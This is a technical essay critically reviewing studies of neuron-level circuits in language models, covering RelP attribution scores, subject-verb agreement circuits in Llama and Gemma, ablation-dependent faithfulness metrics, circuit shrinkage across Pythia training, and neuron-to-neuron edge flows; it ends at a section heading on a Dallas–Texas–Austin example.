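In the text of their paper, they call RelP the best-performing attribution method on this benchmark, which overstates the result. RelP's average of 0.08 only ties with plain edge attribution patching, which is slightly ahead before rounding (0.080 against 0.084). RelP is better on the challenging science questions but worse on the easy ones and on the colour questions. It beats the IG variants on average, using a single backward pass. The comparison also omits GIM, for which Edin and colleagues claim the best results so far on the circuit track.

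The plain gradient does surprisingly well here, given that it failed completely on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. The models and tasks differ, and the benchmark only requires the right connections to rank near the top, whereas the correlation used for GPT-2 Large depends on the size of every estimate. The benchmark's nodes are also whole heads and MLP layers, so there are far fewer candidates to confuse than there would be with neurons. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence that RelP does no harm, but weak evidence that it is better than the plain gradient for neurons.

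Yao and colleagues checked RelP's neuron scores against those from IG on activations with eight steps. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in the fully trained Pythia-1B. They share few approximations, so this agreement makes it unlikely that RelP's top-ranked neurons are an artefact of its frozen nonlinearities. Scoring all MLP neurons at one token position over 400 examples took about 40 seconds of GPU time with RelP and about two minutes with IG.

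Yao and colleagues normally stop the gradient at the outputs of other MLP layers, so a neuron gets no credit for its effects through later neurons. When they removed this restriction, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. They say neither choice is clearly right, because stopping the gradient undervalues neurons that work through later layers, while letting it through credits the same effect twice. Like Kramár and colleagues, they use the scores only to find candidates and then intervene on the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues used ablation to compare RelP with IG on subject-verb agreement, and RelP did better in almost every setting.

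## How few neurons carry subject-verb agreement?

That comparison used four small tasks that Marks and colleagues had put together for their study of SAE features. Each task is a sentence template. A prompt stops just before a verb, and its counterfactual changes only the number of the noun that the verb must agree with. Arora and colleagues give one example of each:

| Task | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual | Verb |
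|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

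(Their paper prints the last counterfactual as "The secretaries near the cars", the same as the original prompt, which must be a misprint.)

In the two tasks at the top, the subject is the last word of the prompt, so the model can get the verb form from that word alone. In the other two, the subject is several words back and another noun comes in between. "The athlete that the managers like" is particularly hard because the nearer noun is plural while the subject is singular. A model that matched the verb to "managers" would continue with "do" instead of "does".

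The templates also limit where the relevant neurons can be. An activation in a left-to-right language model depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The two prompts are identical before the noun that changes, so every neuron there has the same activation on both and a paired score of zero. In "The parents", all neurons with a nonzero score are at the position of "parents". In "The secretaries near the cars", they can be at any of the four positions from "secretaries" onwards.

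### Two steps to 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training. For each task they scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, averaged the scores, and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs, using mean ablation and taking the logit difference between the two verb forms as the metric. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and averaged the results over the four tasks.

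Besides neurons, they did all this for the coordinates of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, and for the features of SAEs trained on each of those three. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection for this model. Each has 32,768 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the vectors it was trained on.

With IG scores, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. The difference is even larger as a fraction of the available units, because each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as MLP-output coordinates.

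The comparison between neuron circuits and MLP-output circuits is well controlled because the down projection is linear, so fixing all neurons at their means also fixes the MLP output at its mean. Arora and colleagues don't mention this. Both kinds of circuit therefore have the same intact model and the same fully ablated model, and differ only in which partial ablations a researcher can choose. The comparison with the residual stream is less well controlled, because ablating the residual stream also removes attention's contribution.

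Switching from MLP outputs to neurons narrowed the gap with SAE features, which still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing IG with RelP. With RelP scores, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million neuron positions, so 200 is fewer than one in 11,000.

The completeness result is more surprising. Without these 200 neurons, the other two million or so produce little of the preference, so the model has few spare copies of the mechanism.

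RelP also improved the faithfulness of circuits made of MLP-output and residual-stream coordinates. It helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. So part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from IG, which ranked some useless neurons above useful ones. The results of such comparisons depend on both the kind of unit and how the units are ranked, and a better ranking might shrink either kind of circuit further. Taking the top scorers also doesn't search for the smallest sufficient set, so 200 neurons is best read as an upper bound for these tasks and this test.

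A neuron that matters at two positions in a sentence also counts as two nodes. For the prepositional-phrase task, Arora and colleagues list the top neurons of a circuit with 500 nodes. Neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears three times, at the subject, the preposition and the last word. Five others appear twice among the highest-scoring entries. The circuit therefore has fewer than 500 distinct neurons.

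### Why the neuron axes might be special

Arora and colleagues attribute the advantage over MLP outputs to the neurons' privileged basis, which favors aligning useful distinctions with individual neurons during training. There is no similar pressure to align them with single coordinates of the MLP output, each of which mixes all the neurons in the layer.

Suppose one neuron contributes 2 logits to the right verb form, and its column in the down projection spreads this effect evenly over all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output. Keeping that one neuron preserves the whole effect. Each output coordinate carries about 0.0005 logits, so preserving 90% of the effect takes about 3,700 coordinates. Real columns are less even, and ten such neurons in the same layer would share the same coordinates, which may be why the measured ratio is about 100 rather than several thousand.

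*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies agreement in Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller Google model, using sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". At the last position, one attention head in layer 13 writes whether the subject is singular or plural into the residual stream, as a direction spread over many coordinates. Neuron 2069 in the MLP layer that follows has input weights whose dot product with the head's output is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, so the neuron converts this direction into a single value.

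Neuron 2069 promotes "are" and "were" when it is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. Its direct contribution to the choice of verb is by far the largest of the roughly 16,000 neurons in its layer. Although this one neuron does much of the reading from the residual stream, counting the stream's coordinates would make the mechanism look widely distributed.

Arora and colleagues support their explanation with the distribution of the IG scores. The scores of neurons are spread more widely than those of the other coordinates, with more extreme values in both directions, so a circuit built from the top of the list needs fewer units to reach the same total effect. But this nearly restates the result, because a few very high scores and many tiny ones are more or less what it means for a circuit to be sparse. The spread alone also doesn't show that the nonlinearity produced it.

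A more direct test would be to rotate the activations $h$ at random and look for circuits among the rotated coordinates. If $Q$ is a random rotation matrix, $Qh$ has the same number of coordinates as $h$ and carries the same information, but its axes have no special relation to the nonlinearity. Finding much larger circuits among the coordinates of $Qh$ than among those of $h$ would show that the axes matter. Comparing $h$ with the MLP output is less direct because it changes the number of coordinates and the place in the layer as well as the axes. The privileged basis is still the most plausible explanation, and Arora and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

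They also observe that the highest-scoring MLP-output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons are spread more evenly over the model's depth. The last layers' outputs go almost directly into the logits, which probably explains why those coordinates score so highly. A circuit concentrated in the last layers would show how the model outputs its choice of verb, but not much of how it determines the subject's number.

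The prepositional-phrase circuit has neurons for both stages. The top neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and generally respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. The strongest neurons at the last word are in the late layers and affect whether the following verb is singular or plural. The highest score, in units of the logit difference, is 0.15 at the subject and 0.52 at the last word. Scores at the last word fall quickly, to about 0.20 for the tenth neuron and about 0.10 for the twentieth.

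A few neurons on the list have negative scores, such as one in layer 31 with −0.14. They push the model towards the wrong verb form, so a circuit without them would favor the correct form more strongly than the full model does.

### Checks with other data and other models

All the scores so far came from pairs of prompts. Arora and colleagues repeated the search with unpaired scores. Circuits made of neurons were again considerably smaller than those made of the other units, and RelP again found smaller circuits than IG.

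However, this check was unpaired only in that it used no counterfactual prompts. The sentences still came from the same four templates, and the metric still required the wrong verb form for comparison. The check therefore supports using RelP without counterfactual prompts, but it doesn't show that the method finds equally small circuits in ordinary text.

They also repeated the unpaired test with ablated units set to zero instead of their means. Neurons were still the sparsest units, and RelP still did better than IG. They don't give a new circuit size, so this check confirms the ranking but not the figure of 200.

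Tests on a different family of models, Gemma 2, used the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits at similar faithfulness and completeness. The difference was also large in the 9B model. Gemma's gated MLP layers use GELU where Llama's use SiLU, so the advantage of neurons doesn't depend on one particular nonlinearity.

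The Gemma results are a little weaker in the comparison with SAE features. Arora and colleagues write that neurons "approach" the performance of SAEs and remain competitive with them. They don't mention RelP when discussing these experiments, which suggests that they scored the Gemma units with IG only. If so, the Gemma results replicate the neurons' large advantage over MLP outputs, but they don't show whether RelP closes the remaining gap with SAEs, as it did in Llama.

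In the Gemma experiments on the 2B model, SAEs with about 65,000 features didn't give noticeably smaller circuits than SAEs with about 16,000. This makes it unlikely that neurons matched the SAEs only because the SAEs were too small to have separate features for the relevant distinctions, at least for a distinction as simple as singular and plural.

### What the 200 neurons don't include

The figure of 200 is an average over four circuits, one for each task. Arora and colleagues built each circuit from a template's training pairs and tested it on held-out pairs from the same template. Success on the held-out pairs shows that the circuit doesn't depend on the particular sentences used to find it, but not that the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" would work in "The secretaries who arrived late yesterday". Because the nodes are neurons at fixed positions, it isn't clear how to apply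 a circuit to a sentence of a different length.

Averaging could also hide large differences between tasks. The circuit is probably smaller when the subject is the last word than when the model has to skip over a relative clause. If the simple tasks needed 50 neurons and the others 350, the mean would still be 200, but the trend for longer sentences would look much less favourable. The checks on scoring, ablation and model choice don't address this, since they all used the same templates and averaging.

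The metric is also narrow, because it compares only the logits of two forms of the same verb. Suppose the intact model gives "are" a logit of 20 and "is" a logit of 16, and the ablated model gives them 10 and 6. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score. But the ablated model might now give "of" a logit of 12 and no longer predict a verb. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two verb forms, which is only one part of continuing the sentence.

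For grammatical number, it seems reasonable to study the choice between singular and plural verbs separately. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the number direction they had found in 50 English examples to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This switched singular verbs to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse, while the most likely tokens other than verbs stayed mostly the same. Number therefore seems to be a fairly separate variable inside that model. Few behaviours of interest can be reduced to a choice between two tokens that depends on one variable, so the size of an agreement circuit is weak evidence about the size of other circuits.

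The count also leaves out attention heads, which keep running when Arora and colleagues ablate neurons. In the simple task, the subject's grammatical number is already at the last position. In the two tasks with an intervening noun, some attention head has to carry it there, as the head in layer 13 does in Gemma 2B. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit for Pythia-1B consists of 18 neurons and one such head. They don't consider this circuit complete, so its smaller size doesn't make it a better result than 200 neurons.

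The faithfulness formula also subtracts any preference that attention produces when all neurons are fixed at their means. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the 200 neurons recover everything that all the neurons together contribute, which may be less than the whole preference. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that MLP layers made most of the direct contribution to the verb choice in Gemma 2B, although two attention layers also had large direct effects. Neurons probably contribute much of the preference in Llama too, but their share may differ.

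The count may also omit neurons in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuits starting at layer 2. Arora and colleagues built on the Marks team's code and don't mention skipping the early layers. If the code still skipped them, the count would leave out some neurons that process the nouns themselves.

The comparison with SAEs is biased against the neurons. Arora and colleagues included an SAE's error term in a circuit as a single node if its score was high enough. The error term is the difference between the actual vector and the SAE's copy, so it contains everything the SAE failed to capture at that position. For an MLP output in Llama, it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Including it can raise faithfulness a lot while adding only one node to the circuit.

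Marks and colleagues, who introduced this setup, wrote that error terms are too high-dimensional and coarse to compare fairly to neurons, so they also plotted their results with some or all of the error terms removed. In Llama, neurons did as well as SAE circuits that were allowed to use error terms. The SAE circuits would probably have done worse without them, so this objection strengthens the case for neurons.

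### How much depends on the ablation

A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on several published circuits, most thoroughly on a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2.

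In the original evaluation, that circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The evaluation fixed the nodes outside the circuit at their means and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they ablated at every position, and also when they used activations from another prompt instead of the mean. The scores were much higher when they ablated connections instead of nodes. When they ablated connections at specific positions, the test closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

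The circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 1 and 4 on two prompts, and the circuit produces 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 75%, which average to 137.5%. Arora and colleagues average first and then divide. For the indirect-object circuit, this order gave the lower scores, so they don't seem to have chosen it to make their results look better.

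Some of these differences matter because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the share of the preceding characters that are "x". To compute this, one of its attention heads uses information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection that carries it. If the information is set to zero instead, the circuit does need the connection. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

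Measuring agreement also requires a choice between mean and zero ablation. Mean ablation preserves the information that a verb is due, so it tests only for the neurons that select the verb form. Zero ablation also removes what all the prompts have in common, so a circuit may need additional neurons to keep the rest of the model working normally. Both tests are valid, but they need not give the same number of neurons. The claim that 200 neurons carry agreement is therefore incomplete without "under mean ablation".

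It is unclear which ablation Arora and colleagues used, because they give two conflicting descriptions. In the main text, they define it as replacing activations with their means. In an appendix on a different benchmark, they describe replacing activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, and say this is identical to the agreement experiments.

The choice between mean and counterfactual ablation may make little difference to the faithfulness scores, because the formula subtracts the fully ablated model's preference as a baseline. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 logits to the preference for the correct verb, all other neurons contribute 1, and both contributions change sign when the subject's number changes. The intact model's preference is then 4. With mean ablation, and as many singular subjects as plural ones, the ablated contributions average to 0, so the circuit alone gives 3,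 the fully ablated model gives 0, and faithfulness is 3/4. Counterfactual ablation reverses the sign of the ablated contributions, so the circuit gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the fully ablated model gives −4. Faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), which is again 3/4.

The two ablations give exactly the same score here only because the contributions in this example add up. In a real model, later neurons respond to earlier ones, so the scores can differ. Miller and colleagues don't subtract a baseline in their study of the indirect-object circuit, so by their measure the same example would score 75% with mean ablation and 50% with counterfactual ablation. The sensitivity to ablation type that they found may therefore be smaller under the formula used for subject-verb agreement.

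The comparison between kinds of unit is more reliable than the absolute scores. All units were ablated in the same way, and neurons did better than MLP outputs under both mean and zero ablation. A 100-fold gap is also much larger than a moderate shift in faithfulness is likely to produce. The claim that neurons match SAE features is less certain, because it depends on two curves lying close together, and a change in the ablation could separate them.

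The checks also don't show how much faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt. The indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 reasonably well on average but did badly on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores well above 100% on some prompts offset low scores on others. The same could happen with agreement. If a circuit gave 1.4 times the model's preference on half of the held-out pairs and 0.6 times on the other half, its average faithfulness could still be close to 1. Near-perfect averages over 40 pairs per task can't rule this out, but the individual scores would show whether it happened.

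## When does a sparse neuron circuit form during training?

The circuits in Llama and Gemma were found in fully trained models, so they can't show where the sparsity comes from. The architecture alone might produce it, since the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually from the first training step. The ranking method might also favour a few neurons whatever the model is doing. Yao and colleagues could test both explanations because they ran the same search on the same models at several points in training.

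They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each. They also used ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Every run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

The prompts have a second noun between the subject and the verb. The model has to prefer "is", "was" or "has" after "The guard near the doctors", and the plural forms after "The guards near the doctors". It gets credit for a pair only if it is right on both sentences. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find neurons and another 192 to test them.

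### Nominating neurons and testing them

This study uses RelP only to pick candidate neurons, because its scores are estimates and it scores neurons one at a time. Two high-scoring neurons may have the same function, and their joint effect is then smaller than the sum of their scores.

The tests use the agreement gap $G$, the average log of the correct verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. Let $G^{b}$ be the gap on the original sentence and $G^{s}$ the gap on its counterpart, still measured in favour of the original verb, so that $G^{s}$ is normally negative. For a set of components $C$,

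$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

The first formula, necessity, measures the fraction of the gap that disappears when $C$ is fixed at its mean activations. The second, sufficiency, measures how far the gap moves towards the counterpart's when $C$ is given the counterpart's activations. In the final Pythia-1B, for example, $G^{b}$ is 3.48 and $G^{s}$ is −3.48. Ablating the circuit described below leaves a gap of 0.76, so its necessity is 78%. Swapping in the counterpart's activations changes the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 83%.

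The researchers measure a circuit's size by ranking all neurons at the subject noun and finding the smallest number of top-ranked neurons with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. They test only powers of two and interpolate between them, so a reported size of 555 means 512 neurons were too few and 1,024 were enough. These sizes aren't comparable to the 200 neurons in the Llama circuits, because those circuits have near-perfect faithfulness, far above the 50% threshold.

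This procedure tests whole sets of neurons, so it doesn't confirm that each one is needed. Yao and colleagues checked that only for the final Pythia-1B circuit. They started with 21 neurons, chosen with RelP and, in a few cases, by hand with another method. They then removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal mattered least, and kept the other 18. We can't infer much about RelP's accuracy from this result, because the researchers had already narrowed the list and chose when to stop.

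### From hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

Up to step 512, the models prefer singular verbs whatever the subject, and none gets even 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, after 1.4% of training, Pythia-1B gets 99.0% right and the median small model 96.9%. Accuracy ends slightly lower, at 94.8% and 91.7%, while the agreement gaps end slightly larger. The behaviour is therefore in place early, but the circuit behind it keeps changing. For Pythia-1B:

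| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Shared with the previous checkpoint's set | Score of head 7, layer 15 | Score of head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 of 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 of 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 of 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 of 21 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 of 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

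(The overlaps are out of the smaller of the two sets. A head's score is its necessity or its sufficiency, whichever is lower.)

Almost all of the shrinking happens before step 18,000, about an eighth of the way through training. The later counts of 21, 41 and 31 probably don't mean much individually, since the only set sizes tested in this range were 16, 32 and 64.

Of the 83 neurons in the circuit at step 5,000, 70 were already among the 555 in it at step 2,000. A random set of 83 from the layers' 131,072 neurons would on average share less than one neuron with the earlier set. The circuit seems to have started as a large group of neurons, then lost most of them and added few new ones.

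Eight of the ten small models need between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and between 6 and 58 at the end of training. Seven of these need fewer than 30 by step 18,000, but the eighth still needs 178 at that point and doesn't get down to 29 until the final checkpoint.

The other two runs had sudden spikes in training loss. In one, a spike around step 83,000 left agreement intact, but none of the 12 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000 are among the 30 in the circuit at the end of training. Evidently, the same model can have different sparse circuits for agreement. The other run had its spike around step 123,000, lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, and had to relearn it. Its circuit had shrunk to 35 neurons before the spike but had 255 at the end of training. The relearned circuit was large, like the one the model first learned, which makes it more plausible that these models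 generally learn agreement with many neurons and need further training to concentrate it in fewer.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the last word also changed during training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 did this, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become more important than either. To see which head a neuron at the subject or the preposition works through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation, then changed it again while holding a head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many neurons that first worked through layer 15 later worked through layer 13.

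Layer 15 is the last layer, so a head there writes almost directly into the logits. The output of a head in layer 13 can still pass through later MLP layers, and neurons at the last word did become more important, with their highest RelP score rising from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end. The table leaves these neurons out because it counts only those at the subject noun. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the last checkpoint, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the growing role of neurons at the last word. The results therefore don't establish that the whole circuit shrinks, although it clearly does at the subject noun.

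Ten of the final circuit's 18 neurons are at the subject, where they are strongly active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular ones. The other eight are at the last word, and five of them make the correct verb less likely.

This circuit also works outside the template used to find it, which was not tested for the Llama circuits. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles, its necessity is 73% and its sufficiency is 82%. It does about as well with new nouns and verbs, and when a relative clause separates the subject and verb. It does much worse when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency drops to 42%, possibly because the neurons at the last word depend on that word being a noun.

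### Could the scoring method produce the trend?

The set of neurons that passes the test shrinks from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end of training. The architecture, prompts and scoring rule are the same at both points, and the agreement gap is nearly the same size (3.21 and 3.48), so RelP does not make every circuit look sparse. This is the best evidence so far that training produces the sparsity. It also qualifies the explanation by privileged basis, since the neurons are a privileged basis from the start. The basis may make it possible to concentrate a behaviour in a few neurons, but training is still needed to concentrate it.

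Yao and colleagues made two checks on their scores. The first tested whether stopping gradients at the outputs of other MLP layers affects how concentrated the circuit looks. With gradients stopped, adding the top 16 neurons to the attention heads at step 2,000 gives 12% of the necessity gain and 18% of the sufficiency gain from adding the top 1,024. At the final checkpoint, the shares are 52% and 65%. When the researchers let the gradients through, the shares are 11% and 16% at step 2,000, and 55% and 66% at the final checkpoint. The two methods' rankings differ a good deal further down the list, but this hardly affects how concentrated the circuit looks.

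For the second check, they rescored the neurons with Integrated Gradients. All 18 neurons of the final circuit rank in the top 35 under this method, as they do under both versions of RelP. But this check covered only the final checkpoint, where the circuit is already sparse.

The 31 neurons at the end of training pass the causal test, so a small sufficient set exists there, but the 555 at step 2,000 are only an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set. If RelP ranks neurons less accurately early in training, a better method might have found a much smaller set that passes, and part of the shrinking would come from improved rankings. The gradient check covers step 2,000 but keeps RelP's other approximations, so it doesn't fully rule this out. Yao and colleagues report that one causal evaluation takes one or two seconds, so ablating each of the top 1,024 neurons separately at step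 2,000 and ranking them again would test this in about half an hour.

I don't think rankings alone are likely to explain a drop this large, particularly one that recurs across seeds.

 Chance errors in the scores would have to fall in the same direction in nearly every run.

### Do other training runs show the same thing?

Earlier research on the same models didn't find this trend. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuit sizes sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated, with no clear pattern. However, their nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, which each count as one node whether the behaviour uses 500 of the layer's neurons or five, so this method couldn't have detected the shrinking. The two studies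 agree that attention heads can swap roles while the behaviour stays the same.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) tracked individual neurons for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onwards. The final set of neurons built up gradually, and those already present at a given checkpoint accounted for an average of 79% of all the arithmetic neurons' contribution at that checkpoint. This resembles the persistence of the agreement neurons, in a larger model and on a different task. But the analysis starts after most of the agreement circuits had shrunk, and it doesn't measure how few neurons would be enough for the task.

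Other models show much more turnover. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, scored the neurons of OLMo-7B on 906 facts and associations and compared the top 1% at successive checkpoints. The overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, peaked at 10.2% and fell to 4.9% by the end. At most about a fifth of the top neurons therefore remained in the top 1% at the next checkpoint. Ablating the top 1% nevertheless removed about 96% of the model's performance on these facts, so a model can depend heavily on a small set of neurons even while that set keeps changing.

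Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found something similar in OpenCoder-1.5B for 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". For each element, he selected the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. On the 16 elements where he could measure the effect on predictions, performance levelled off within the first 4% of training, but removing the neurons selected at each checkpoint did more damage as training continued. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats (natural-log units) more than removing a random set at the first checkpoint, 0.25 more at the 4% mark and 0.40 more at the end. In the final model, removing the neurons selected at the 4% mark did no clearly greater damage than removing a random set.

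These results don't contradict the agreement study, because the sets of neurons are so different. Wilam's sets contain 7,373 neurons each, chosen by how strongly they respond rather than how much they contribute to the output. Wang and colleagues selected neurons by contribution, but they pooled twelve kinds of relation and counted only each neuron's direct effect on the output. A few decisive neurons could persist in both models while the thousands ranked below them enter and leave the sets. Nobody has checked this by running the agreement search on OLMo or OpenCoder.

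It is also unknown whether neuron circuits shrink in the same way in larger, gated models such as Llama. Pythia's MLP layers have no gate, and its training was short by current standards. Many newer models finish training on selected data with a falling learning rate, which can change circuits considerably. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the necessity of a circuit for indirect objects in OLMo-2-1B was 50 to 70% through the main part of training, but only 9 to 13% after such a final stage. That circuit consisted of components larger than neurons, but a neuron circuit found before the final stage might not describe the released model either.

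## Can a multi-step inference be followed from neuron to neuron?

The agreement circuits are essentially lists of neurons. A list can show how few neurons a behaviour depends on, but not how they affect each other, which matters when an answer takes more than one step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and "Austin" from its training text and never use Texas. We would expect to find neurons related to Dallas and neurons that promote "Austin" in both cases, so we have to know which neurons affect which to tell the two apart.

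### From a list to a graph

Arora and colleagues score the connection between two neurons, called an edge, much as they score a single neuron. The difference is that they explain the activation of a later neuron instead of the model's output. For a source neuron $s$ and a target neuron $t$, the RelP edge score without a counterfactual prompt is

$$\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t}(x) = v_s(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde v_t}{\partial v_s},$$

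where the tilde again marks the linearised backward pass. The score estimates how much of the target's activation comes from the source.

Edge scores for different targets aren't comparable. Adding 1.0 to a neuron that hardly affects the answer matters less than adding 0.1 to one that decides it. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge score into a flow:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t}(x)}{v_t(x)}\cdot \mathrm{RelP}_t(x).$$

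The fraction is the share of the target's activation that comes from the source, and $\mathrm{RelP}_t(x)$ is the target's score in logits. Their product is the part of the output that passes along this edge.

Dividing by the activation also gives the flow the correct sign. Suppose the target's activation is −5.0 and its score is 3.0 logits, so it helps the answer by being negative. If the source contributes −1.0 to that activation, the flow is (−1.0 / −5.0) × 3.0 = 0.6 logits. The flow is positive because the source makes the target more negative, which helps the answer.

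A source neuron can affect a target directly or through other neurons in between. To measure the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP layer between the two, so it can pass only through the residual stream and attention. If they let the gradient through those layers, they get the total effect, which includes every route.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" neuron has an activation of 2.0, a "Texas" neuron 4.0, and a neuron that promotes "Austin" 5.0. In the linearised model, each unit of the Dallas neuron's activation adds 1.0 to the Texas neuron and 0.5 directly to the Austin neuron. Each unit of the Texas neuron adds 0.75 to the Austin neuron, and each unit of the Austin neuron adds 0.6 logits to the output. The neurons' own scores are then 1.5 logits for Dallas, 1.8 for Texas and 3.0 for Austin, and the edges are:

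| Edge | Edge score | Share of target's activation | Flow (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | 2.0 | 50% | 0.9 |
| Texas to Austin | 3.0 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Dallas to Austin, direct effect | 1.0 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Dallas to Austin, total effect | 2.5 | 50% | 1.5 |

The direct flows out of the Dallas neuron are 0.9 to the Texas neuron and 0.6 to Austin, which add up to the Dallas neuron's score of 1.5. So 60% of its influence goes through the Texas neuron, and 40% goes directly to Austin. The total effect of Dallas on Austin doesn't show this split, because it would be 1.5 logits however much of it went through Texas. Drawing the total effect in the same graph as the edge from Dallas to Texas would also count the route through Texas twice.

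Direct effects therefore suit a graph better, and graphs of learned features use them too. For example, *circuit-tracer*, a software library for graphs of transcoder features, computes the direct effect of each active feature on every other feature and on the output logits. Edge scoring had already used the idea of stopping gradients at other MLP layers, and Yao and colleagues applied it to single neurons.

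An edge is "direct" if no other neuron lies between the two it connects, so a direct edge can still pass through an attention head, for example from the word "Dallas" to the last token of the prompt. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, the edge can show what the head carried but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Testing the edges on verb agreement

Arora and colleagues returned to subject-verb agreement to test the edge scores. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges per example because each pair of neurons can have an edge in only one direction. They ranked the edges by the size of their flow, kept the top ones, and removed any neuron left without incoming or without outgoing edges. Then they measured faithfulness and completeness as before.

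The paper compares direct RelP effects, total RelP effects, and ten-step Integrated Gradients on inputs. Direct RelP effects did best, reaching a faithfulness of over 80% with about a tenth of the edges. The paper also gives the number of edges as about 100,000, but that would be a fifth of the 500,000 total, not a tenth. The figure may be 50,000 rounded to the nearest power of ten. The paper also says the circuit kept "high completeness", which presumably means that it did well on this measure, since lower values are better under the paper's formula.

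The result favours direct effects over total effects, but it doesn't confirm individual edges. Arora and colleagues used the same evaluation as for the neuron circuits, which ablates whole neurons. If they didn't ablate the discarded edges separately, discarding an edge changes the result only if it causes a neuron to drop out. The test then wouldn't detect a badly wrong score for an edge between two neurons that both stay in the circuit. A stricter test would block one neuron's influence on one other neuron and leave the rest of the model alone. Yao and colleagues did something close to this when they held an attention head's input fixed to see which neurons acted through it.

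The edges are also much less sparse than the neurons. The 200 neurons that reproduced agreement almost perfectly can have at most 19,900 edges between them. Keeping just those edges should give near-perfect faithfulness, but when edges are ranked by flow, it takes 50,000 or 100,000 of them to get above 80%. That is 50 to 100 edges for each of the 1,000 neurons, too many to follow one by one. A readable account of a multi-step inference needs further simplification, which Arora and colleagues did by hand for the question about Dallas.

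### Dallas, Texas, Austin

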